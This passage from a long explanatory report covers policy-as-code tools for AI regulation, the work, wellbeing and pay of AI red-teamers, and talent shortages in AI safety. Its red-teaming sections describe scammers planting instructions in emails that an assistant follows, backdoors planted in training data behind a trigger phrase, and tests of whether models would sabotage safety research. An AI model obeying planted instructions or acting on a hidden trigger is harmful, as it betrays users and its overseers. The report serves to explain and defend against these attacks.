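The company's incident software sends OPA a small file of facts, the "input". OPA checks the four conditions and returns "true" if they all hold, or the default, "false", if they don't. To add the 24-hour deadline, the engineer can write a second rule with the same name, and OPA will return "true" if either rule holds. OPA only returns the answer, so the incident software has to act on it, for example by calling the lawyer on duty.

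Missing facts can cause errors that nobody notices. If no reviewer has filled in `critical_incident`, the second condition fails and OPA returns "false", just as it does for an incident that a reviewer has cleared. If `state_report_sent` is missing, the "not" in the rule makes that condition true, so OPA treats the report as unsent. An engineer can avoid the first error by storing "yes", "no" or "undecided" for each judgement and writing another rule to flag the undecided cases.

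*A Technical Policy Blueprint for Trustworthy Decentralized AI* (Kassem, Banks et al., 2025) proposes a stricter separation between deciding and enforcing, for organisations that share data or models without fully trusting each other. To download a hospital's dataset, for example, a researcher sends the policy engine evidence, such as signatures from the data's owners. If the evidence meets the policy, the engine issues an approval for the download. A separate program, the guardian, controls the data and releases it only to someone with an approval. If the hospital later decides to charge for access, the engineer changes only the policy, not the guardian. But a mistake in the policy affects every guardian that accepts approvals issued under it.

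### Rules for agents and for answers

An access policy usually ends in "allow" or "deny", but an AI agent will sometimes meet a case that a person should decide. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a machine-readable file that accompanies an agent and sets out its rules. Each rule names who is acting, the action, the thing it affects and any condition, and ends in "allow", "deny" or "require escalation". A card for an agent that helps prepare SB 53 reports might allow it to read incident logs, forbid it to delete them, and require a person's approval before it sends a report to Cal OES.

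The card also lists the evidence the agent must record, along with any exceptions. Each exception needs a named approver, a reason and a time limit. A program called a validator checks the card for mistakes, such as an end date that falls before the start date. It also rejects a card if the company would delete logs before the next scheduled review, but it cannot check whether a rule reflects the law correctly. An agent that merely reads its card might ignore it, so an engineer still has to connect the card to software that blocks forbidden actions.

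IBM's Granite.Trust format covers the content of a model's answers. *Granite. Trust Policy Tools* (Baracaldo, Mello and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tourist application that receives questions about alcohol. Where adults may drink, the policy for questions about minors and beer requires an explicit refusal. The reply can mention the legal drinking age but cannot explain how to avoid an age check. Where alcohol is illegal, the policy covers every question about it and requires a polite change of subject, perhaps to non-alcoholic drinks. Each policy also names an "exception", a signal to other software that someone has crossed the policy's boundary.

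OPA could not enforce these policies by comparing values, because the lists of permitted and forbidden content are in ordinary English. IBM's tools can instead pass the policy to another AI model, Granite Guardian, which judges whether a reply breaks it. This allows much richer rules than Rego does, but the model may be wrong, and its judgments are harder to predict than a formula's results.

IBM's researchers also tried the format with small groups of users. Six people, including lawyers, security specialists and AI scientists, reviewed policies for 102 risks and reduced them to 80, partly by removing duplicates. The technical staff mostly commented through the version-control system, while the lawyers preferred messages and meetings. In a second trial, three legal experts wrote a policy from scratch and copied the file into Word to edit it.

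Both groups largely ignored the fields for the type of reply and the exception. Baracaldo and colleagues suggest that software developers can easily add these later. But the type of reply determines whether a user gets a refusal, a warning or a human adviser, so leaving it to developers lets them make part of the policy decision. Nine people are also too few to show how well the format would work across a large company.

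### Extracting rules by machine

All these tools need somebody to turn prose into rules first. *Executable Governance for AI* (Datla, Vurity and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can do this, using a system called Policy-to-Tests. The system divides a document into paragraphs and picks out those likely to contain a duty or a prohibition. A language model then fills in a form for each rule, stating who must do what, any conditions and exceptions, and what evidence would show compliance. Another model looks for errors, and the system repairs them, merges duplicates and marks which rules are testable.

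For comparison, two people independently extracted rules from a sample of passages, and a senior reviewer settled their disagreements. In the table, the score for finding passages runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the system misses a passage that contains a rule or picks one that does not. The score for details measures how closely the completed forms matched the human versions.

| Document | Unique rules extracted | Testable | Finding passages | Matching details |
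|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 8–15 | 51 | 33% | 0.79 | 0.24 |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework, selected parts | 117 | 44% | 0.83 | 0.26 |
| US health privacy rule (HIPAA) | 77 | 86% | 0.75 | 0.26 |
| Microsoft Responsible AI Standard | 140 | 75% | 0.84 | 0.30 |

Datla and colleagues describe the machine's rules as closely matching the human ones. That is fair for finding passages but not for the details, which an engineer would have to enforce. The averages for details may include zeros for passages the system missed, but even then the average for the passages it found would be below 0.45 in every document. In a separate comparison, the best result with a stronger model, GPT-5-mini, was 0.39.

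Some of the difference may come from the documents. The human annotators mostly agreed about which passages contained rules, with a score of 0.83 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed less about whom a rule applied to (0.63) and what hazard it addressed (0.64). The study also reports 427 unique rules, but the four documents account for only 385. The other 42 seem to come from an unidentified fifth document.

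The system is cheap. It processed the four documents for about $20, while an experienced person needs five to eight minutes per rule, or roughly four to seven hours for the EU extract alone. The rules can also be useful. When the researchers used three rules from the health privacy law to filter an assistant's answers to 60 prompts, the rate of violations fell from 34% to 5%. But these were rules that software could check from the answer alone, and another language model decided what counted as a violation.

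SB 53 would probably be difficult for this system. Datla and colleagues warn that it can confuse "may", "should" and "shall", lose track of cross-references and mishandle nested exceptions, and that its format may not capture rules about time. SB 53's reporting duty has two deadlines and an exception inside a definition. The law also encourages, but does not require, developers to report incidents involving less powerful models, and a system that confused "should" with "shall" could turn this into an obligation.

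### One governance officer and eight colleagues

Even when a set of rules is correct, someone has to convey it to the people who build the product. In *Engaged AI Governance*, Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026) studied this at a start-up that makes AI tools for training and supporting industrial workers. About ten people worked in development and related roles. Jarvers was also the company's AI Governance Officer, and until the study he alone had translated between law and engineering. The company's products did not fall into the EU AI Act's high-risk categories, but its leaders wanted to prepare in case future ones did.

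Jarvers reduced the relevant articles of the Act to 14 requirements, drawing on earlier work with legal scholars, and adapted them with the chief technology officer. In November 2025 he presented them to seven developers and a product owner in a workshop. It lasted 90 minutes, the most time that management thought it could afford. The staff described what they already did about each requirement, suggested actions, and ranked these by effort and benefit. The researchers surveyed them before and after, an outside facilitator took notes, and Jarvers followed three of the actions for eight weeks:

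- **Logging.** Two developers spent 32 hours installing a tool that records what the AI system does. They had wanted it anyway, to investigate customers' complaints. It met only part of the Act's logging requirement, because certain high-risk systems must record which person checked a result and the tool identified only the customer's organisation.
- **Telling users that they are dealing with AI.** A two-hour check found that the product already did this.
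- **Technical documentation.** Jarvers and three developers spent eight hours drawing diagrams of the system. The developers thought these had negligible value apart from compliance. The team also didn't know whether the diagrams would be enough, because the European Commission had not yet published its simplified template for small companies.

The logging case shows why the role requires both legal and technical knowledge. A lawyer might not know that the tool recorded organisations rather than individuals, and a developer might not know that the difference mattered. Logging individuals would mean changing how users log in, and could conflict with data privacy.

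The workshop improved some attitudes. One participant now saw governance "less like a necessary evil". But seven of the eight still agreed that governance competed with product quality for time and money. They also still saw little value in requirements that mainly serve auditors. The developers still could not interpret the law themselves, and Jarvers kept final responsibility for compliance. If he left, the company would presumably have to find someone else who could do both parts of the job.

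This was one small company that already held two relevant certifications, and the participants gave their names in a survey run by the colleague who had led the workshop. Their favourable comments are therefore weak evidence. Their complaints about time are more convincing, because they had less reason to exaggerate those to him.

### Does code hide a political choice?

One objection to policy-as-code is that it can make a political or legal choice look like a technical detail. If an engineer starts the SB 53 clock when a reviewer reaches a conclusion rather than at the first alert, the company gets more time, though legislators voted for neither version. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos observe that the EU AI Act also leaves companies discretion over how to comply, and that managers, governance officers and lawyers usually make those choices while developers implement them.

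Somebody has to interpret the rule whether or not it is written as code. If it stays in prose, one employee may start the clock at the alert and another at the review, and neither may write down why. If the interpretation is written as code, colleagues can read it, test it and see when it changes. Mavračić similarly argues that companies otherwise scatter their obligations across contracts, risk registers and system settings, which gradually diverge.

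This is a good reply for people who can see and understand the code. A regulator normally can't see a company's internal checks, and SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, so the public might never learn that a company starts its clock late. A partial remedy is to keep a plain-language note beside each rule that gives the interpretation and names the lawyer or manager who approved it. In IBM's first trial, the person who approved the policies had real authority in the organisation, which is sensible for the same reason.

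Some choices should not be left to the engineer. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, before he signed SB 53, so SB 53's narrower scope was a political decision. A company can still choose to report an incident like the Hugging Face attack, but its software should label the report as voluntary. California also still has to decide how to implement SB 53, and *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that those decisions will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and around the world.

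### Skills

The list below is an inference from the SB 53 example and the studies above. The first job needs more programming and the second more drafting, but both draw on most of these skills:

- **Close reading of legal text.** The engineer has to notice that a deadline runs from discovery, or that one law defines the same term twice.
- **Knowing when to ask a lawyer.** Staff at the start-up found that even simplified requirements "could mean everything and nothing".
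- **Programming and testing.** This includes structured data, version control and a policy language such as Rego, and the habit of checking what happens when a fact is missing.
- **Knowledge of the company's systems.** The engineer needs to know what the logs contain, and what it would take to record more.
- **Understanding of AI models.** Without it, the engineer could not say what evidence would show that a model had deceived its developer.
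- **Explaining and negotiating.** Developers have other deadlines, and lawyers may want to work in Word.

Professional certificates and policy fellowships may teach parts of this. Practice with a real product is harder to replace, because the gap in the start-up's logging became apparent only after the developers installed the tool.

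## What does an AI red-teamer do?

Armies used red teams long before AI developers did. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red team" to Kriegsspiel, a table-top war game adopted by the Prussian army in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) traces it to the Cold War, when red stood for the Soviet Union in American military exercises.

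Some military red teams later also began to question their own side's thinking. Before the Yom Kippur War of 1973, Israeli analysts agreed that Arab troop movements were no threat. After the war, Israeli intelligence set up a unit to argue against prevailing assumptions. A US Army school at Fort Leavenworth now teaches officers to do the same.

Computer security practitioners mostly took up the first task, playing the enemy. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency began asking independent evaluators to simulate attacks on classified systems. In the 1990s other organisations hired "tiger teams" for similar work.

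Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, at first to look for ordinary security holes and for inputs that fool a classifier. After the release of ChatGPT, the company began connecting language models to tools and databases, and the team also had to look for harmful answers. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products by October 2024. A public contest at DEF CON in 2023 brought the term "AI red team" to a wider audience.

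### An engagement, step by step

Suppose a company is about to release an assistant that summarises a user's emails, and asks a red team to test it first.

The team and the company first agree which harms matter most. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting with a harm and working backwards to what could cause it. For example, a user might click a malicious link in a model's summary of an email. A scammer could cause this by writing instructions into the email, and the weakness would be that the model follows them. Microsoft's team records each attack under the same headings: the system, the person acting, the methods, the weakness and the impact.

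*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) advises red teams to write down exactly which threats they are testing for and keep to them, because red-teaming takes too much time to cover everything. A threat need not involve an attacker. For example, a bereaved user might ask an AI assistant to summarise messages of condolence and get a cruel reply. The agreement for the test should also say which computers and accounts the team may access, and when it must stop.

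Next, the team needs access, which for the email assistant would mean test accounts full of invented messages and preferably logs that show which part of the system failed. If the company also supplies a version without safety filters, the team can tell whether the filters or the model stopped an attack. Outside testers depend on the developer for all of this. CyberScoop reported in 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic had given American and British government researchers access to their models.

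The team then designs tests to suit the product. Some attacks may be too complex for a small model to follow, so trying them would waste time. The tests also depend on the setting, since a model that summarises patients' records can do more damage than the same model helping someone write fiction. For the email assistant, the tests might cover messages from strangers, attachments, several languages and users in distress. They should also include plenty of ordinary emails, because an assistant that refuses to summarise those is useless even if it is safe.

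The team has to repeat its tests because a model can answer the same question differently each time. In a test for gender bias, Microsoft's team sent each prompt to an image generator 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. Fifty attempts are enough to find a common failure but will probably miss a rare one. If a system fails once in 100 attempts, and the attempts are independent, there is about a 60% chance that none of the 50 will show the failure. The team would need 299 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Software can send the repeated prompts while people investigate any odd results.

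Security flaws are easier to grade than harmful answers because the team can usually reproduce a flaw, explain it and estimate the damage. With a harmful answer, the team may not know how often it will recur or why it happened, and people may disagree about whether it is harmful. Microsoft is therefore writing guidelines with outside experts for conversations with distressed users. The guidelines describe the situation, give examples of acceptable and risky replies, and list the possible harms by severity. Bullwinkel and colleagues think a harmful answer is probably worse if an ordinary user can trigger it by accident than if it takes deliberate effort. A cruel reply to a bereaved user might therefore deserve a higher severity grade than the same reply to someone who spent an hour provoking it.

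A red-teamer's report should let a stranger reproduce each finding. It should give the version tested, the steps taken, the number of attempts and failures, and the likely victims. At Microsoft, the red team's work ends with the report, and the product team develops the fix. The UK's AI Security Institute sends its findings to developers, British officials and other governments. Majumdar and colleagues want the industry to have a shared system for such reports, because a flaw in one company's model may also exist in another's. The AI Security Institute and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre have explored how far the usual procedures for disclosing software flaws would work for AI safeguards.

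After the fix, the team repeats the original tests, tries variations and checks that ordinary emails still work, because a fix can create new problems. Microsoft went through several rounds of testing and fixing with its Phi-3 models. Some engagements have no planned end. OpenAI says the UK institute has been testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse since May 2025, and that this work is ongoing and not tied to a single launch.

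### Four kinds of red-teamer

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) sorts the people in past exercises into expert red-teamers, subject experts and crowd workers. The job advertisements below suggest dividing the expert red-teamers further into security engineers and machine-learning researchers.

A security engineer looks at the systems around the model. In a Microsoft application that processed video with AI, the red team found an outdated component that could have let an attacker reach the company's internal systems. A biologist or crowd worker who only used the application would have had no reason to suspect this flaw. The developers updated the component and isolated it from the network. In another case, outside researchers reconstructed encrypted replies from GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot without exploiting any weakness in the model.

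Machine-learning researchers can find problems that began in training. For example, an attacker might plant documents in the training data so that the model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a particular phrase. Ordinary tests of the finished product would probably never include that phrase. The UK institute's red team studied such attacks with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, and concluded that they may be easier to carry out than researchers had believed. The red team has also tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research, and these tests require some idea of how training could produce such behaviour.

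The subject expert can tell whether an answer is dangerous. A security engineer might rate confident laboratory instructions as highly dangerous when a biologist would know they could not work, or dismiss a dull-looking answer that supplies the one missing step. Microsoft's team has relied on subject experts in several operations because neither its own staff nor an AI judge could assess the material. Lawyers could judge whether an answer is defamatory, and a native speaker might recognise a threat that a translation would hide.

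For some tests, it may matter less than expected whether a red-teamer speaks the language. Microsoft's team tested its Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. The models' safety training had been only in English, but their refusals carried over surprisingly well to the other three languages. However, these languages all have a lot of training text, and the team does not know whether the result holds for less common ones.

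Several hundred crowd workers will use an email assistant in ways that four specialists would not think of, so they are well placed to find accidental failures. Some also recognise insults that others miss. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) studies red-teaming by people who belong to stereotyped groups and discusses its emotional burden as well as its benefits.

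These differences are inferences from individual cases. A proper comparison would give all four kinds of worker the same system and the same number of hours. Some people, such as biologists who program, may also fill more than one role.

### Has the practice become too narrow?

Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI developers have adopted too little of the older practice. In their view, a red team's original purpose was to question a plan while people could still change it. AI companies mostly test models they have already built for bad answers. But many failures come from earlier decisions, or from how a model interacts with users and other software. An assistant that sometimes follows instructions in an email may do little harm if it can only write summaries. If it can also send emails, the same weakness could expose the user's private messages.

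They therefore want red teams to examine seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At inception, the red team would ask whether the email assistant needs AI at all. At the design stage, it might question whether the assistant should be able to send messages, and at retirement it would check what happens to the stored emails. Red teams would still test the model as well. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* similarly complains that AI red teams concentrate on the model and ignore easier ways for an attacker to reach the same goal.

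Majumdar and colleagues' complaint about models does not fit Microsoft's team well. The team began with application security and still looks for stolen credentials and data leaks. In one operation it combined several weaknesses, not all of them in the model, to extract users' private data. Majumdar and colleagues cite the Microsoft report as evidence of what other teams neglect. Their complaint about timing fits better. In every published case study, the model or product was ready to test, and none describes the red team asking whether Microsoft should build the product.

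The UK institute's red team is closer to their description. According to the AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest- Red Team*, it has three parts. One looks for misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Another tests safeguards against misuse, and the third tests the controls developers put around a model in case it misbehaves. Most of the team's publications are about models and safeguards, but its research on planted training data covers one of the earlier stages, and its work on controls goes beyond the model.

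Other parts of the AI Security Institute study some of the wider effects. In April 2026 its Human Influence team published research on how the phrasing of a question affects a model's tendency to flatter the user. The following month the institute announced a partnership with Microsoft that includes research on societal resilience. The institute therefore examines more than the teams with "red" in their names cover.

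The evidence supports the complaint that red teams arrive late more than the complaint that they examine only models. However, these two teams are among the better-resourced ones, and others may have a narrower scope. The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 is a good argument for testing whole systems, because someone who read only the model's answers would not have found a gap in the sandbox.

But a red team that covered all seven stages would need designers, lawyers and managers, and would duplicate much of what policy engineers and auditors do. Majumdar and colleagues accept that coordination would be difficult, and that methods from computer security may not transfer to systems whose behaviour varies from one run to the next. A cheaper improvement would be to invite a red-teamer to the first design meeting, when a dangerous feature is still easy to remove.

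### Skills and pay

Two job advertisements from summer and autumn 2026 show how much the work can vary. The AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team* is for research scientists, who choose questions and design experiments, and research engineers, who build the software to run them. Anthropic's *Red Team Engineer, Safeguards* (2026) is mainly for people with a background in computer security.

| | AI Security Institute | Anthropic |
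|---|---|---|
| Main task | Attacking frontier models' safeguards and building tools to automate this | Searching the company's products for abuse, from payment fraud to attacks on agents |
| Background | Hands-on research with large language models | Penetration testing, red-teaming or application security |
| Evidence of ability | Peer-reviewed publications in leading machine-learning venues | Published vulnerabilities, blog posts or bug bounty reports |
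| Programming | Clean, documented code for experiments | Custom test software and web security tools |
| Annual pay | £65,000–£145,000 | $320,000–$405,000 |

The institute describes its list as examples and does not expect any one applicant to meet all of them. Anthropic calls its list minimum qualifications but encourages people who lack some of them to apply. The institute's highest salary would match Anthropic's lowest only if a pound were worth more than $2.20. This comparison is rough because the jobs differ in seniority and location, and the institute also contributes 28.97% of base salary to a pension.

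Machine-learning researchers can also find red-team work at AI developers. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)* is a role on a small research team within the company's policy organisation, which is working on self-improving AI in 2026.

The advertisements and the engagement described above together suggest this list of skills:

- choosing the few harms that are worth testing for
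- thinking like an attacker, and like a confused or unhappy user
- designing experiments, including knowing how many attempts a claim needs
- programming well enough to repeat a test hundreds of times
- understanding either how models learn or how attackers break into software, and preferably both
- recognising when only a biologist, lawyer or native speaker can judge an answer
- writing a report that a developer can act on

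Subject experts and crowd workers need fewer of these. A chemist who grades answers for a week can leave the programming to colleagues.

### Working with harmful material

Some red-teamers spend their days getting models to produce violent, sexual or hateful material. Unlike content moderators, who review what other people have posted, they also have to ask for the material, often while playing the part of someone who wants it. Pendse and colleagues argue that this could cause guilt as well as distress.

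There is little direct evidence of what AI red-teamers do. For *AURA*, Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024) surveyed 67 content workers in the summer of 2023, interviewed 22 people, and later held workshops with 14 to check their conclusions. Most participants were content moderators or data labellers. Only nine of those surveyed and seven of those interviewed did any red-teaming.

In the survey, 61% of all workers spent 30 to 40 hours a week with the material they review or generate. The median for red-teamers was 15 hours a week, with one and a half hours at a stretch. People who worked longer without a break tended to sleep worse. The correlation was 0.43, so the length of these stretches accounts for about 18% of the variation in sleep. On average, participants rarely had nightmares or intrusive thoughts. The survey cannot show that the work caused the poor sleep, and its participants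 may not be typical because it was anonymous and relied on referrals.

The interviews describe one worker who read white supremacist blogs to learn how their writers use language, and then discussed the material with colleagues. Zhang and colleagues report that red-teamers could feel worse about themselves the better they became at the job. That finding needs more support. "Moral injury", the distress of acting against one's own values, was among the challenges that workshop participants were least inclined to recognise. But only one participant described themselves as an AI tester, so the workshops could not settle whether moral injury is a problem for red-teamers.

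Research on related activities offers limited evidence about the mental health risks of red-teaming. *I've Seen Enough* (2025) examined content moderators using diagnostic interviews by trained assessors, which are more reliable than a questionnaire. It concludes that the work may put some moderators at greater risk of mental health problems, but does not conclude that the work causes them, and it suggests that red-teamers could face similar risks. Pendse and colleagues cite an experiment in which people gave electric shocks to a character they knew was virtual. The participants still showed physical signs of stress, but less when the character appeared only as text, which is closer to a conversation with a chatbot.

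*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), an Anthropic study, surveyed the crowd workers who reviewed its red-team conversations. They generally liked the task, and some asked for more, though the survey may have missed workers who disliked it and stopped.

The researchers recommend several protections:

- Employers should describe the material in the job advertisement and train new staff to cope with it.
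- Managers should vary the assignments and pay crowd workers for their time, not for each task completed.
- Red-teamers should be able to use prepared prompts. One told Zhang and colleagues that it was reassuring not to have invented them.
- After a session in character, red-teamers should talk about how it felt, as actors do. They could use a separate computer account for the role.
- Employers should offer support from people who understand the work, and tell staff what their findings have achieved.

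Contractors need these protections too. One of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees said wellbeing sessions were "not for vendors", meaning outside contractors. Many people with access to professional support did not use it, including four of the nine red-teamers in the survey. Pendse and colleagues suggest a professional body spanning companies, similar to an actors' union, that could negotiate time for debriefing and help contractors get health insurance.

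Most of these ideas come from other professions or from workers' suggestions, and it would take a trial to show which ones help red-teamers. Warning applicants takes so little effort that it is worth doing without one. Neither advertisement in the table mentions disturbing material, although both jobs may involve less of it than testing for hate speech or child abuse would.

### Comparing results and judging competence

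Red teams often report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that worked. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that such rates often cannot support claims that one system is safer than another or one method of attack more effective. Suppose two teams run the same attacks on the same system, and each attack works on 2% of attempts. One team counts every attempt and reports 2%. The other tries each attack 50 times, counts it as successful if any attempt works, and reports about 64%.

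Teams may also use different prompts or disagree about what counts as harmful. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), which draws on 22 interviews with practitioners, describes how they use their own judgement to define red-teaming, sort behaviour into risk categories and evaluate the resulting test data. Governments have not agreed on methods either. Raconteur reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have objected to the differences between the British and American institutes' tests.

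Small samples add to the difficulty. If a team sees no failures in 50 attempts, the true failure rate could still be almost 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) distinguishes gaps in the evidence that more data would close from those it would not. For example, more attempts would give a better estimate for the attacks tested, but would provide little evidence about an attack nobody had thought of.

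An employer therefore cannot rank red-teamers by their success rates or speed. A high success rate may mean an easy target or a generous definition of success, and a low one may mean that the developer had already fixed the obvious flaws. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the UK institute's red team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. To separate the team's skill from the chatbot's weakness, a reader would need to know how long other teams would take on the same version.

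This may be why both employers ask for published work. A new vulnerability that others have confirmed is better evidence than a percentage, but the requirement excludes people whose best findings are confidential. Pendse and colleagues note that non-disclosure agreements typically cover the flaws red-teamers discover.

A fairer test would give every candidate the same system, access and time. The employer could plant several flaws, including one outside the model and one that only an ordinary user would be likely to trigger. It could then ask a developer to reproduce each finding from the candidate's report alone. Candidates should also get credit for real flaws the employer did not plant, since much of the job is finding unexpected ones.

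## How scarce are these specialists?

An employer who can't tell which candidates are good may leave a post empty even when good people have applied. Vacancies alone therefore don't prove that red-teamers are scarce, and the same goes for formal-methods engineers and policy engineers. There seems to be no published count of the people in any of the three roles, so the evidence consists of indirect indicators. Each of them can have causes other than a shortage:

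| Indicator | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Unfilled posts | Employers want more people than they have | Several sites may carry the same advertisement, or an employer may leave one up permanently |
| Time to fill a post | Employers struggle to find someone acceptable | A slow hiring process has the same effect |
| Pay | Employers are competing for the same people | High pay may reflect an expensive city or a rich employer |
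| Applicants per place | Many people want the work | One person may apply to ten programmes, and many applicants may be unqualified |
| Headcount | The field is small or large | A small field may also have few jobs |

The indicators are more convincing together. If posts stay open for months while pay rises and employers reject most applicants as unqualified, a shortage is a likely explanation.

Some of the numbers show only that demand is growing. In March 2026 Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the security training company SANS, found more than 2,500 advertisements for AI and machine-learning security engineers. According to SANS's *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026), such jobs barely existed three years earlier. The count doesn't show how long the posts had been open or how many appeared on more than one site. Hiring plans are even weaker evidence. MATS, which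 runs research fellowships, advertises in *Recruiting Lead* for someone to fill at least 40 full-time posts in a year, but many of those posts may be unrelated to proofs, policy or red-teaming.

### METR's vacancies

METR, which tests frontier models independently of their developers, is the best-documented case of an employer with money but too few staff. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider in an article published in August 2026 that a shortage of talent, not money, was holding the organisation back. Business Standard's September report on the article says METR has around 35 staff and a highest advertised salary of $503,000. 金融界's fuller account in Chinese, *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), reports that Barnes would ideally make the team many times larger. Neev Parikh, a METR researcher, said the shortage limited how many questions the team could study, especially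 about how models reason internally.

Barnes's claim that METR can afford more people, at least, is believable. Business Standard reports that METR has since secured commitments of about $71 million. That would pay 35 people $503,000 a year each for four years if METR spent it on nothing else.

But METR could have difficulty hiring even if qualified people exist. Its president, Chris Painter, told Business Insider that METR's salaries are similar to those at AI companies but come without shares. METR has none to offer because it is a non-profit, and to stay independent it also refuses money from frontier developers and their staff, although it accepts computing power. Painter also thought more of the companies' employees might join METR if there were a clear system of regulation. If he is right, some of the people METR wants already work for the developers whose models it tests.

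METR's pay has risen, as one would expect in a shortage. In 2024 or earlier, METR offered research engineers $180,000 to $420,000. In 2026, it advertised a job titled *Member of Technical Staff, Research* at $250,000 to $450,000, with much higher pay possible for exceptional researchers. The bottom of the range rose 39% and the top 7%, without adjusting for inflation. This comparison is rough because the two jobs may not be equivalent.

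It is harder to establish how long METR takes to fill a post. METR posted the 2026 advertisement on 10 March, and a job site still listed it on 12 June. METR may have hired several people or nobody through it in those three months.

### Thousands of applicants

While METR struggles to hire, many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what people in the field have published about hiring. The review forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will graduate in 2026. It also counts roughly 15 to 20 governance and policy fellowships, and gives a guess of "mid-hundreds" for the number of fellows they produce each year.

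A 3% acceptance rate means about 33 applications per place, but one person may apply to several programmes. If every applicant applied to five similar programmes, there would be fewer than seven people for each place. The rate also doesn't show how many applicants could do the work. The review divides fellows into research and governance, so it doesn't show how many are learning to red-team a model, and it has no category for formal methods.

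In late April 2026, its author collected posts and documents from about the previous three years. The author also interviewed five senior operations professionals and talked to several other people in the field. The acceptance rates come from the author's own research, which was unpublished at the time. The author acknowledges other weaknesses, including having been in the field for four months and taking much of the material from a few prolific sources, above all MATS. The author found "close to zero information" in public about the hiring needs of governance organisations.

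It also reports that many research fellowships, and at least a few in governance, tend to accept fewer people than they have room for, which is hard to reconcile with a simple surplus of applicants. Either most applicants fall below the standard, or the programmes are rejecting people who meet it.

### Too few experienced people

The review relies heavily on a study by John Teichman of MATS, who interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. They described a shortage of senior researchers who can supervise others. Each can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of the work suffers, so even well-funded organisations can't take on many beginners. These organisations look instead for people who can choose their own projects and need little help.

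This explains how an employer can have hundreds of applicants and still have an empty post. Suppose a red team has two senior members who can each supervise three juniors, and all six junior places are full. A seventh junior would add little, however talented, so more applications from graduates wouldn't help. Another senior member would do senior work and make room for three more juniors.

Research managers may be scarcer than researchers. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) calls research management a substantial bottleneck, partly because people who care about AI safety usually want to do research themselves. It suggests hiring project managers and executive coaches from other fields, since a good research manager need not be a great researcher.

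Teichman's study synthesises impressions and gives no counts. He interviewed fewer people about governance than about technical work. MATS also trains researchers, so it has an interest in what employers say they need, though the finding that the field has plenty of juniors does not favour a programme that trains them. An earlier MATS study, *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, drew on 31 interviews and also found demand for experienced experimenters and for managers. When a reader asked how well its predictions had held up, MATS replied that it had not specifically checked.

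Ordinary security employers report a similar pattern. For SANS's *The Evolving Cyber Workforce* (2026), 947 people answered questions about hiring, most of them security leaders and more than half in North America. The last column below is recalculated without respondents who had not hired at that level.

| Experience | Hardest level to recruit | Average post takes six months or more | The same, among those who had hired |
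|---|---|---|---|
| Entry (0–2 years) | 4% | 10% | 11% |
| Junior (2–5 years) | 6% | 20% | 22% |
| Mid-level (5–10 years) | 23% | 33% | 36% |
| Senior (10–15 years) | 22% | 55% | 62% |
| Expert (15 years or more) | 27% | 52% | 68% |

The remaining 18% found every level equally hard. SANS describes the 55% as a share of senior hires, but each respondent gave an average. A firm that hires one senior person a year therefore counts as much as one that hires fifty.

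The survey covers all of cybersecurity, and its top categories don't apply directly to AI. ChatGPT is less than four years old, so an AI red-teamer with 15 years' experience must have gained most of it attacking other kinds of software. An employer who insists on long experience with language models will find almost no candidates.

SANS disputes the usual account of a shortage. When it asked which was the bigger problem, 60% chose gaps in their current team's skills and 40% chose being unable to hire enough people. Only 17% named a lack of qualified candidates as the main obstacle to closing the skills gap, compared with 36% who named budgets and 21% who named time. But in a separate question about hiring, which allowed up to three answers, 42% named unqualified candidates, second to salary at 46%. SANS also sells training, so it has a financial interest in emphasizing skills gaps.

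### Selection that rejects good candidates

Some employers may be turning away people they need. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports 25 interviews, 18 with experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven with organisation leaders and people who match candidates to jobs. One organisation received 670 applications for one post. Estimates of the time spent on each candidate ranged from 30 seconds to about five minutes, so reading 670 applications would take between about six and 56 hours. Recruiters reading that quickly will tend to look for familiar names and programmes.

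In interviews, five people on the hiring side described screening questions, such as which events a candidate had attended, that test community membership more than skill. Three organisations found it hard to judge qualifications from outside the field. One hiring manager regularly saw at least 20 candidates per round who looked ready to advance, and some interviewees had met employers who would rather leave a post empty than risk hiring the wrong person.

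Teichman's interviewees attributed such caution to a lack of time for supervising people. An organisation in that position can't risk a bad hire, so it trusts a recommendation from a known colleague more than a publication or an interview. This is sensible for each employer, but across the field it means that a capable penetration tester who has never worked with an AI safety researcher has no easy way to prove their ability.

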